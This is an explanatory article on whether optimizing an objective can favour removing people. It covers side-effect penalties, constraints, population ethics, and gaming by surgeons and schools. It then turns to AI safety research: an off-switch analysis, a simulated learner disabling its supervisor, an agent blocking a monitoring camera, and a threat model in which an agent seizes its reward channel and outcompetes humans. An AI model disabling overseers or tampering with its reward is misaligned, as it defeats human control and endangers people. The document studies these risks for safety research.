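# Can removing people be the best way to satisfy an objective? Cases, and the side-effect penalties meant to prevent it

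## Objectives that depend on people, and penalties for side effects

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. Many objectives refer to people or rely on people for their measurement, which raises the question of whether a system could score better once some of those people are gone. A widely repeated story about a military drone that attacks its operator has made the idea familiar, but the question is about scoring, so it applies to a floor-cleaning robot as well as to a weapon. Researchers in a related area look for formulas that keep a system from damaging whatever its objective leaves out.

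### What an optimal policy is

A household robot might have the job of keeping a kitchen floor clean. Its designer turns the job into a reward, a number the robot receives at each step, such as one point for every minute the floor is clean. The kitchen's state at any moment includes where the robot is, where the mud is and who is in the room. After the robot takes an action, the kitchen moves to its next state. This move is called a transition, and it may be partly random. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward with the actions available to the robot.

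Suppose a family keeps walking mud across the floor, so that a robot mopping behind them keeps it clean for only 40 minutes in the hour. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door, it can shut the family out and keep the floor clean for all 60, so the optimal policy is to lock the door. This is "a logical result of optimisation" only in the sense that, among the available actions, the one that removes the people scores highest. It requires neither hostility towards the family nor an error of reasoning. If the robot could not lock the door, the same objective would lead to a different result.

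Researchers usually write such a set-up as a Markov decision process. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses S for the set of states, A for the set of actions, r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for the probability of the next state given the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following a policy from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the same total when the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. Many formulas also need a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the robot off for one step.

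A better learning algorithm would not stop the robot from locking doors. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines the side effects it studies as those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy. If anything, a less capable robot is safer, since it may never discover how to lock the doors.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a small theorem that formalizes the absence of malice. It applies to a learner whose objective contains only its own reward, when neither that reward nor the learner's inputs depend on which outcomes count as harm to others. Swapping the labels, so that harm counts as help and help as harm, changes neither the learner's training nor its final behaviour. In Balogh's simulated world, where people ask for water and a learner has its own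 work to do, such a learner missed requests at a rate of 0.354 per step. It poisoned practically nobody, but only because it almost never gave anyone water. Balogh notes that the theorem does not show that richer training could never produce care for others, or that what a large language model has absorbed about care has no effect.

### The measured, the evaluators and the overseers

People can matter to an objective in three ways, and one person may well fill more than one of these roles.

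An objective may depend on people because it measures their condition. A system that must raise a household's average contentment could do so by driving out the least contented member. An objective may also depend on people as evaluators, whose reports, ratings or button presses supply the measurement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an absence of messes and hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new ones. Finally, an objective may depend on people as overseers, who can veto, correct or switch off the system. A robot told to fetch coffee will fail if somebody turns it off on the way, so it gains by disabling the switch.

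Hiding from evaluators is a mild case. Amodei and colleagues point out that when a human is part of the mechanism that delivers reward, an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get the reward.

There is a known exception for overseers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options: act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot's objective is whatever the human values. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because a rational human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The uncertain robot therefore keeps its off switch working. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human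 might err. The result depends on the human's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. In the paper's example, an autonomous car carrying a toddler should not let the toddler switch it off.

When the objective is fixed and known, the incentive returns, and rules against harming other people may not cover the overseer. In one of Balogh's simulations, a supervising program ends the learner's run whenever the learner proposes something harmful, but the learner can disable the supervisor. Once the reward for helping falls below about 0.82 of the reward for the learner's own work, the best policy is to disable the supervisor, which breaks no rule about the people who want water. At a ratio of one half, the learner frequently disabled the supervisor in all five runs.

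### Why nobody can list every forbidden harm

Designers can't reliably prevent side effects by adding a penalty for each harm to the objective, because they can't be confident of having thought of every harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that set this problem for machine learning, gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase, but the robot might still short out a socket or gouge a wall. Anything the objective omits carries no weight, so an optimiser will cause a major disruption to it for even a tiny advantage at the task. The paper concludes that the designer meant something closer to "do this task, subject to common sense about everything else", and that the second half is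 difficult to write down.

Lindner and colleagues divide the true reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers know their task, so they can usually get the first part roughly right. The second part has to cover everything else that could happen.

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes fewer than L of them, and all the attributes draw on a common stock of resources. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed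 resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), two of which are included in the objective. Total utility rises for a while and then falls, whichever pair the designer picks.

Driving a neglected attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster. To show that utility falls below any given level, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have to assume that the attribute can fall far enough and that gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss indefinitely. The argument also depends on shared resources, since a robot that can clean the floor without using anything the family needs has no reason to take it from them. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts Russell's claim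 as likely when a system pushes some quantity unusually high, but finds it less obvious when the quantity only has to reach an ordinary value. The post still counts holding a quantity steady as a dangerous kind of optimisation. By contrast, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the attribute model and finds conditions under which an objective can lead to catastrophe even though it includes every attribute that people care about, so a complete list would still have to get the values right.

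### Penalty, constraint and ranking

What designers have proposed instead are general terms that cover harms they did not foresee. These come in three forms.

A penalty subtracts points for changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is a baseline, the state of the world against which one measures change (for instance, the state had the robot done nothing), d is a deviation measure, the formula for how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and β is the penalty weight. Two of their examples show what the weight is for. One robot can save a moment by walking through a vase; another has to break eggs to make an omelette. Say that an irreversible breakage costs 5 points after weighting, the shortcut saves 1 point and the omelette earns 50. The first robot walks round the vase and the second makes breakfast,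 although nobody told either of them which breakages were acceptable.

A hard constraint rules out options regardless of how much reward they would earn. The agent chooses the option with the highest task reward among those that meet a condition such as "the risk of injury is at most δ".

Unlike a constraint, a penalty can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Suppose a robot loses 100 points for injuring someone. If a shortcut that injures someone is worth 60 points, the robot stays on the long route. If the shortcut is worth 150, the robot takes it and comes out 50 points ahead. A constraint that forbids injury rules out the shortcut however many points it is worth.

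A larger penalty only raises the reward at which the agent starts to prefer harm. In Balogh's water world the helpful action earns 3 points, so a learner that faces a penalty c for harm prefers harm once its own work earns more than 3 + c. That threshold is 103 points for a penalty of 100 and 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000. Balogh also shows that if the agent's values for its actions always stay between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough, because the largest possible gap is between a forbidden action worth M and a permitted one worth −M. So the case against penalties is weaker for a machine with capped rewards than for one whose possible gains nobody can bound. Very large penalties also create problems of their own. *SARC* (2026), which builds a similar example with two actions, notes that the reward signal becomes numerically unmanageable as the penalty grows. With an impact penalty,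 a weight that is too large leaves a robot unable to do its job.

Searching for the right weight can also fail. In *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, so that the task is to minimise cos x + c · sin x, the solution is π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit, and 0 for every c above 1, which leaves cos x at its maximum. No weight gives the correct x, which lies between the two. Lindner and colleagues describe the same jump for impact penalties, where a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go directly from a robot that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. One response, in *Calibrating Conservatism for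 Scalable Oversight* (2026), is to replace the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, in order to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations.

Constraints require somebody to know what to forbid. A general rule such as "never make the starting state unreachable" would prevent the agent from making an omelette, even if the household needed food. With narrow rules such as "never break this vase", somebody would have to list everything the agent must not do, and nobody can finish that list. A constraint may also leave an agent with no permitted option when every available action causes some harm.

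The remaining form, lexicographic ranking, is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent compares options on the top objective, say the probability that nobody comes to harm, and considers the task only to break ties. It will choose a 99 per cent chance of safety and one point over a 98 per cent chance and a million points. Unlike a constraint, a ranking always returns an answer, because it selects the least harmful option when every option is harmful. It also keeps reducing risk below the tolerance δ at which a constraint would stop.

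Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain why no choice of weights can reproduce this in general. If one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible gain, a single number per outcome cannot represent the preference, and the agent needs at least two numbers, compared in order. They concede that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Under a strict ordering, a difference in risk too small to matter to anyone overrides any amount of useful work. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore allows a margin ε on each higher objective and treats options within that margin as close enough to equal.

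In present systems, penalties work when the designer can specify the offence and check for it. In *RLVP* (2026), agents that learned from the outcome alone solved their tasks but, in nearly every episode, broke simple rules of conduct, such as reading something before changing it. Adding a penalty for each breach brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. Developers also combine trade-offs with absolute rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks the model to weigh most considerations against one another but also sets a few hard constraints on what it should never do.

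## Improving a total or an average by removing people from it

Removing the least contented member of a household raises the household's average contentment. Philosophers argued about this way of improving a score in the 1950s, when discussing a moral theory.

### The ruler who must minimise suffering

Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim at the "least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, answered him with an example. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer before they die if the ruler doesn't use it, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering must use it. Smart thought this act would be wicked and took that as a reason to reject the theory.

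The result depends on the available actions, as it does for the robot that locks the kitchen door. A ruler without the weapon would have to rely on doctors and food. Smart did not think the killing had to be painless, because the toothache and illness that most people would otherwise suffer usually outweigh a brief pain now.

Smart admitted that the example does not quite work against Popper himself. Besides reducing suffering, Popper had proposed two other principles, which Smart shortens to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who destroys humanity presumably violates both. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and in this case no one would be left to suffer. He added that anyone who takes reducing suffering seriously should let it override the other two principles, but that does not follow if those principles are hard constraints.

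The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument three years earlier, against a theory he held himself. *The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes that theory as the view that some evils are so bad that no good can counterbalance them. Hedenius's version applies more widely than Smart's, because on this theory even someone who values happiness a great deal would have to destroy the world if one such evil lay ahead.

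In *Exit duty generator*, Häyry tries to keep the focus on suffering without this result. Under his theory, people should reduce the frustration of two needs: not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. If helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory defers the case to a fuller ethical analysis. That presumably stops the ruler, whose subjects have not agreed to die, but it also means the formula gives no answer when people's needs conflict.

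### Killing and replacing

Smart's own remedy was to count happiness as well. Under traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if no other available act leads to a greater sum of positive minus negative well-being. Destroying humanity would then mean losing all the happiness that people would have had, so if their lives are good on balance, the ruler should not use the weapon.

Knutsson argues that total utilitarianism has a similar problem. Dale Jamieson pointed out in 1984 that a total utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people replace them. If the replacements would be even slightly happier in total, the theory requires the killing, even in a paradise where nobody suffers.

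Traditional utilitarianism also recommends killing in some cases where negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose the present population would have 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and a replacement population would have 30 and 20. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 6 to 10, so a traditional utilitarian must replace everyone. A negative utilitarian who has only these two options must not, because suffering would rise from 4 to 20.

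Defenders of either theory can reply that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which suffer. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. An attempt to replace humanity with happier beings might fail and leave nobody alive. Knutsson thinks this reply helps both theories about equally, though he does not claim to settle the question. Another defence is that a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out mass killing. Knutsson answers that such a character would not change the theory's test of a right act, so the killing could still be right.

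The comparison has a weakness, because a ruler with only a bomb can kill everyone but can't replace them. Knutsson responds that killing everyone without replacing them is harder than people assume. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and the technology most likely to kill everyone, artificial intelligence with human-level ability across many fields, might then create many more sentient beings. He also holds that positive well-being does not exist. Few people would accept this, but his argument that both theories face the problem does not depend on it.

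### Totals, averages and fixed rosters

The same effects show up in a group of five people whose welfare is 9, 8, 7, 3 and −2, where 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The table shows the scores as an optimiser removes people one at a time, starting with the worst off. In the last two columns, all five stay on a fixed roster, so the total is always divided by five and each missing person gets a set score.

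| People left | Total | Mean of those left | Roster mean, missing = 0 | Roster mean, missing = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 3, −2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 8, 7, 3 | 27 | 6.75 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 24 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 9, 8 | 17 | 8.5 | 3.4 | −2.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 | −6.2 |

Removing a person with welfare w changes the total by −w, so removal raises the total only if that person's welfare is below 0. An optimiser of the total stops after one removal.

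Maximising the mean protects people less than maximising the total does. If n people have mean welfare m, removing one with welfare w changes the mean by (m − w)/(n − 1), which is positive for anyone below the mean. The person with welfare 3 has a life worth living, but removing them still raises the mean. Somebody is always below the mean unless everyone is equally well off, so the removals continue until only one person, with welfare 9, is left.

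Minimising suffering is an even worse objective if one counts every pain in every life, as Smart does. Even the person at 9 sometimes has toothache, so only an empty world would have no suffering.

A fixed roster stops the optimiser from gaining by shrinking the divisor. But if missing people score 0, the roster mean is the total divided by five, and removing the last person still raises it, to 27/5 = 5.4, because 0 is higher than that person's welfare of −2. With a score of −10, the same removal lowers the mean to 17/5 = 3.4. In general, if nobody else's welfare changes, removing someone raises the roster mean whenever the score for a missing person is higher than the welfare that person would have had. Someone has to choose that score, and leaving it out of the formula is also a choice. An instruction to reduce the number of people with cancer doesn't specify how to count the dead, so killing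 the patients also satisfies it. Formulas that add up people's power need a value for the dead as well.

Giving missing people a very low score doesn't always prevent removal, because gains to the others can outweigh this penalty, as they can any other. Removing the last person lowers that person's score by 8 points, from −2 to −10. If the other four can share that person's house and food and each gain 3 points, their welfare becomes 12, 11, 10 and 6, the total after the penalty is 29, and the roster mean rises to 5.8.

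Scoring the dead at −10 also rewards an optimiser for keeping people on the roster, almost regardless of the consequences. A dying patient whose score is −9 may want treatment to stop, but the optimiser does better by continuing it. If the roster treats moving away the same as dying, the optimiser also does better by locking people in.

A designer could instead freeze each missing person's score at its last value. Removing the person at −2 would then gain nothing. But if the person at 9 is about to fall ill and drop to 4, removing them the day before would keep their score at 9.

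Newcomers create a further difficulty. If the total includes only the people already listed, it leaves out a baby born next year, and the optimiser can take from the baby to give to the people listed. If newcomers count, replacing people can again raise the total. For example, if the optimiser removes the person at −2, enters −10 in their place, and adds a newcomer at 9, the total rises from 25 to 26.

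Finally, a roster needs a date, and removing people before that date costs nothing.

### Patients whom surgeons did not operate on

In December 1990, New York State began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, with both raw figures and figures adjusted for how ill the patients had been. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published adjusted figures for hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. These "report cards" covered only people who had the operation, so they left out patients whom surgeons turned down.

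In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for the effect on patients by using a difference between bypass surgery and heart attacks. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals have little say in who arrives with one. The researchers used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, covering about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart-attack patients. They measured how ill people already were by hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year. They then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

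After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were 4 to 5 per cent less ill by this measure, relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients were not. The chance that a heart-attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 per cent. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

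The sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass, and hospitals took longer to treat them. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against a base rate of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) had already found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell, and they credited the report cards with improving care. Dranove and colleagues also found a fall when they looked only at people who had the operation, whose death rate within a year dropped by about one percentage point. Among all heart-attack patients, they found no such fall and some weak evidence of a rise. Their explanation is that surgeons were operating on healthier people, which lowers the average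 death rate after surgery even if care doesn't improve.

In one survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, but other surveys found little effect on decisions.

Risk adjustment should have kept surgeons from avoiding high-risk patients. If the formula assigns a frail patient a higher risk of dying, operating on that patient should not, on average, worsen the surgeon's adjusted results. But the formula includes only what is in the database, which may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. The surgeon can see the severity and avoid patients whose risk the formula underestimates. Even when the formula is right on average, results still vary by chance, so a surgeon who fears one ruinous year has a reason to avoid the patients whose outcomes vary most. Weak surgeons also have a reason to choose healthy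 patients, because their results with those patients look nearly as good as a strong surgeon's.

Not all of the sorting was harmful. Teaching hospitals took on a larger share of the most severely ill heart-attack patients, as one would hope if report cards help people find the best care. Whether surgeons refused the sickest patients outright is also less clear. The bypass rate for sicker patients hardly moved in the main comparison with all other states, and fell by about one percentage point only when New York and Pennsylvania were compared with three neighbouring states. The data end at most four years after the first report cards, so they would not show any long-run improvement in surgeons' skills.

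Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a hospital could not improve its figures just by declining to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust change in who got surgery there and a drop of 0.6 points in heart failure. This is only mild support, since similar federal report cards had covered every state for years and the new ones probably changed little.

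### Pupils whose scores do not count

Schools can sometimes decide whose results count toward their own average. From the 1996–97 school year, Florida used the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test to identify low-performing schools, but it did not count the scores of pupils in most disability categories. One of the excluded categories was learning disability, and schools have some discretion over which pupils to place in it. A school could therefore raise its average by reclassifying a weak pupil as learning disabled.

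In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) used more than 4.3 million yearly records to follow pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties between 1991–92 and 1998–99. They compared each pupil with the same pupil in other years, so that lasting differences between children would not affect the results. In the simplest version of their analysis, the test raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points, when only 8.9 per cent of pupils were in one.

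That figure is probably too high, because schools were already placing more pupils in exempt categories before the test was introduced. The share rose from 7.3 to 8.8 per cent over the four years before the test and reached 10.8 per cent by 1998–99. Once Figlio and Getzler allow for this trend, the effect is about 1 percentage point for better-off pupils and 5 for pupils poor enough to get free lunches. In the two counties where they had earlier test scores, a stricter version of the estimate gives 1.2 and 2.8 points.

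Fourth grade was the first in which scores had consequences for the school. Among third-graders on free lunches who were not yet in an exempt category, the share whom schools moved into one by the following year rose from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent. There was no significant change at the other grades compared, or among better-off children. Half a percentage point is small, but the timing is persuasive because a general drift towards more diagnoses would be unlikely to produce a jump in just that year. Reclassification also rose more for pupils with low maths scores and in schools with many poor pupils, which were most at risk from the test.

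Researchers elsewhere found similar behaviour using other methods. Texas rated its schools using sharp cut-offs, so a school just short of a better rating had more to gain from excluding a pupil than one well clear of the cut-off. Cullen and Reback (2002), as Figlio and Getzler describe their work, used this difference and found that schools shaped the pool of test-takers in response. Jacob (2002) found that low-achieving pupils in Chicago's struggling schools were the most likely to end up in special education.

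*Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) reports that tenth-grade scores and school ratings rose in Texas as more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school. This association does not show how many of those pupils the schools pushed out. The study also found that elementary schools excluded low achievers from the state test and showed gains that did not appear on another test with no consequences attached.

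The obvious fix is to count the pupils who had been exempt. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required schools to include pupils with disabilities and to report on them as a group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would keep reclassifying pupils as disabled, but for new reasons. Pupils with a disability can get extra time on the test, which helps almost anyone. A school could also place a few strong pupils with mild dyslexia in the disability group to raise that group's pass rate.

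Choi used records that follow Texas public-school pupils into work, for 1994 to 2019. When Texas began to count special-education pupils in school ratings, schools exempted more of them from the test, mostly those with low past scores. Being exempted made these pupils less likely to finish high school or have a job as adults.

Florida discouraged schools from using special education to remove weak pupils from their averages, but apparently left them other ways to do it. Its McKay scholarships let any pupil in special education take a voucher to another school, so a school that reclassified a child this way risked losing the child and the money. According to a blog post from the Independence Institute, a think tank, schools then avoided special education and reclassified weak pupils as having limited English. The evidence is thin, but this behavior is what one would expect if schools compare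 what they could lose by each method.

Pressure on schools does not always have this effect. *When Does Accountability Work?*, a long-run study of Texas in Education Next, found that pupils at schools in danger of a failing rating later went to college more often and earned more. The exemptions came mainly from stronger schools seeking a high rating, and low-scoring pupils at those schools later finished college less often and earned less.

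### Leavers from English schools

In England, a state school's 2026 results cover the pupils who were on its Year 11 roll on 15 January 2026, according to the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data*. Pupils take their GCSE exams in Year 11, at age 15 or 16. The school's results therefore leave out a pupil who leaves in December but include one who leaves in February. The department rejects requests to remove even a permanently excluded pupil from the results if the exclusion came after the January census.

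In England, removing a pupil mainly in the school's interest is called off-rolling. In research for the schools inspectorate Ofsted, YouGov (2019) found that many teachers readily identified it as a way to manipulate exam results and league tables.

FFT Education Datalab, a research group that works with official school records, followed the 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7, usually the first year of secondary school, in January 2020. About 518,000 of them, or 85 per cent, finished Year 11 at the same school, and 44,000 moved to another mainstream school. The other 46,000 left the mainstream state sector, and the researchers could find no destination for 24,000 of them. Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to move or leave. The group's *How many pupils leave schools between Year 7 and Year 11?* describes these rates as largely stable over the last few years.

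It is much harder to tell how many of these departures were off-rolling. In *Off-rolling* (2019), Ofsted counted more than 20,000 moves between Years 10 and 11 in a single year and did not know where about half of the pupils had gone. It identified around 340 schools with exceptional levels of movement two years running, up from about 300, but warned that there might be legitimate reasons.

In an earlier cohort, which finished in 2017, FFT Education Datalab found about 15,400 leavers with no results that counted for any school. It estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of them had emigrated, moved to another part of the UK or died, which leaves more than 6,000 who had not. The Education Policy Institute, a think tank, counted over 60,000 Year 11 pupils with an unexplained exit from a school in the previous five years. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the institute said it could not conclusively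 call these exits off-rolling because the data do not show whether a move was in the pupil's interest. Schools do not have to record why a pupil left, according to Schools Week's *Far more children missing from school than DfE estimates, says EPI*.

In one confirmed case, inspectors rated Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk inadequate after finding that off-rolling there was "well established" (Allen-Kinross, *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU*).

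A school's published results can depend heavily on whether pupils who left are counted. FFT Education Datalab recalculated schools' results so that each pupil counted towards every school they had attended, in proportion to the time they spent there. In some schools the GCSE pass rate fell by as much as 17 percentage points. This does not show that those schools removed pupils on purpose.

The same group once proposed time-weighting as a reform, and Tes reported its view that the change could make schools more inclusive. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) warns that some schools might still try to lose pupils to reduce their weight in the calculation. For the five people in the table, if the person at −2 leaves four-fifths of the way through, the weighted mean is (27 − 1.6)/4.8, or about 5.3, which is still better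 than the original 5. If that person leaves after one-fifth of the time, it is (27 − 0.4)/4.2, or about 6.3. Time-weighting therefore reduces the reward for a late removal more than for an early one.

A simpler option is to publish the number of leavers next to the results without changing the formula. Readers could then see that a school had lost a quarter of its pupils, after allowing for joiners, as 24 schools in the 2020 cohort had. They would also need to know where the pupils went, since some of these schools are near colleges that recruit at 14.

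The government has adopted a fixed roster for one narrow case. A school can ask to have a Year 11 pupil recorded as Year 10, which removes the pupil from that year's results. Under the Department for Education's *Remove a pupil that has been added back to the data*, pupils whom schools moved down this way in 2025 count in the 2026 results even if they are no longer on the roll, though the school can ask for an exception in some cases. A pupil who leaves the school before the January census of Year 11 still does not count in its results.

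## An agent that takes control of its own reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by experience which actions lead to reward. The reward reaches the agent by a physical route, such as a sensor and a cable, or a person pressing a button. Schools and surgeons could raise a score by changing whom it counted, but an agent might interfere with this route instead, making its score high whatever happened to the people it was supposed to describe. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that very capable agents are likely to do this. In a shorter version for the public, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that people would probably not survive it.

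### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The number is always accurate, so the designers have left nothing out of their measurement. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

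Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. These numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so more experience of the same kind can't show which hypothesis is right.

An experiment will distinguish the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. While the box shows 0.4, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. Because the reward arrives through the camera, the agent receives 1 and has to drop the box hypothesis, and no experiment could give the opposite result. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that". From then on, the agent's plans take no account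 of the box or the condition of the people the box reported on.

*MONA* (2025), a paper about agents that cheat over several steps, describes a toy world in which an agent can earn more reward by blocking a camera. The agent pushes boxes around a small grid, usually four squares by four, and earns 1 point for each box that falls into a hole. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in. The agent can avoid this by parking a box in front of the camera and then pushing in the others. It loses 0.01 points per step and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the total penalty is never more than half a point, which is less than a second box earns. The camera oversees the agent but does not supply its reward. The agent can also find the trick by trial and error, without any theory of where reward comes from, so the example supports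 only part of Cohen's argument.

### Six assumptions

Cohen went through the argument's assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The assumptions concern agents much more capable than people.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
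3. It does not begin by treating the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. The test is cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some plan would probably let it take over the world.
6. A very capable agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test with the sheet of paper. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 points per step, and capturing the camera would earn it 1 point per step if the camera hypothesis is true, which the agent thinks has only a 1 per cent chance. With 10,000 steps to go, finding out is worth about 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40 points on average, while a one-step test loses at most 0.6 points. With five steps to go, finding out is worth only 0.02 points, so the agent should not run the test.

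After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Taping a card over the lens would work until somebody noticed and switched the agent off, so the agent also has to deal with anything that might disturb the setup, such as the "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans" listed in The Conversation. Using more energy can always make the camera a little safer. In Cohen's example, the agent would act to raise its chance of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, because its objective doesn't penalize energy use. People need some of that energy to grow food, and by the sixth assumption the agent would outcompete them for it.

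Some of these people are a threat to the camera, much like the operator in the drone story. The rest would die because they use energy, even if they never went near the camera. Removing them would free resources the agent could use to make its score slightly more secure, whereas removing an unhappy member of a household raises the average directly.

The last step, in which the agent takes every joule, is less certain than the one with the sheet of paper. Cohen says that an agent almost sure of full reward forever would be wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. The same caution might stop it before it got that far. Two of the six assumptions also contain the word "probably", so even if all six are true, the argument shows only that the outcome is likely.

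### Objections and the assumptions they attack

The third assumption fails for a chess program. The simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from winning. The alternative, that it is on a planet called Earth where a computer simulates a game and decides who has won, is so much more complicated that the program would never use a move to test it. Cohen accepts this, but his argument is about agents that do useful work in the world at large. Such an agent already has to understand cameras and computers, so it needs little extra to consider the camera hypothesis.

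Designers might try to break the same assumption on purpose. They could show the camera false numbers during training and press a button to signal that those rewards do not count. The camera hypothesis would still fit with a small amendment, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each such amendment makes the camera hypothesis more complicated but leaves the box hypothesis as simple as before, so enough of them might lead the agent to favor the box hypothesis, a possibility Cohen would like someone to investigate.

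Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a more basic objection to the first assumption, arguing that trained systems do not pursue reward itself. On this view, reward determines which behaviours survive training, and the system need not learn that reward exists. One of the podcast's hosts compared this to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, which improves the dogs without any of them learning about the selection.

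*Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide, describes a mechanism that supports Turner's argument. In a common design called actor-critic, the agent judges a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, because the reward arrives only after it acts. Training makes the estimate accurate in familiar situations. Capturing the camera is unfamiliar, so the estimate for that plan could be low, and the agent would then leave the camera alone. The estimate could just as easily be too high for some other plan that nobody intended.

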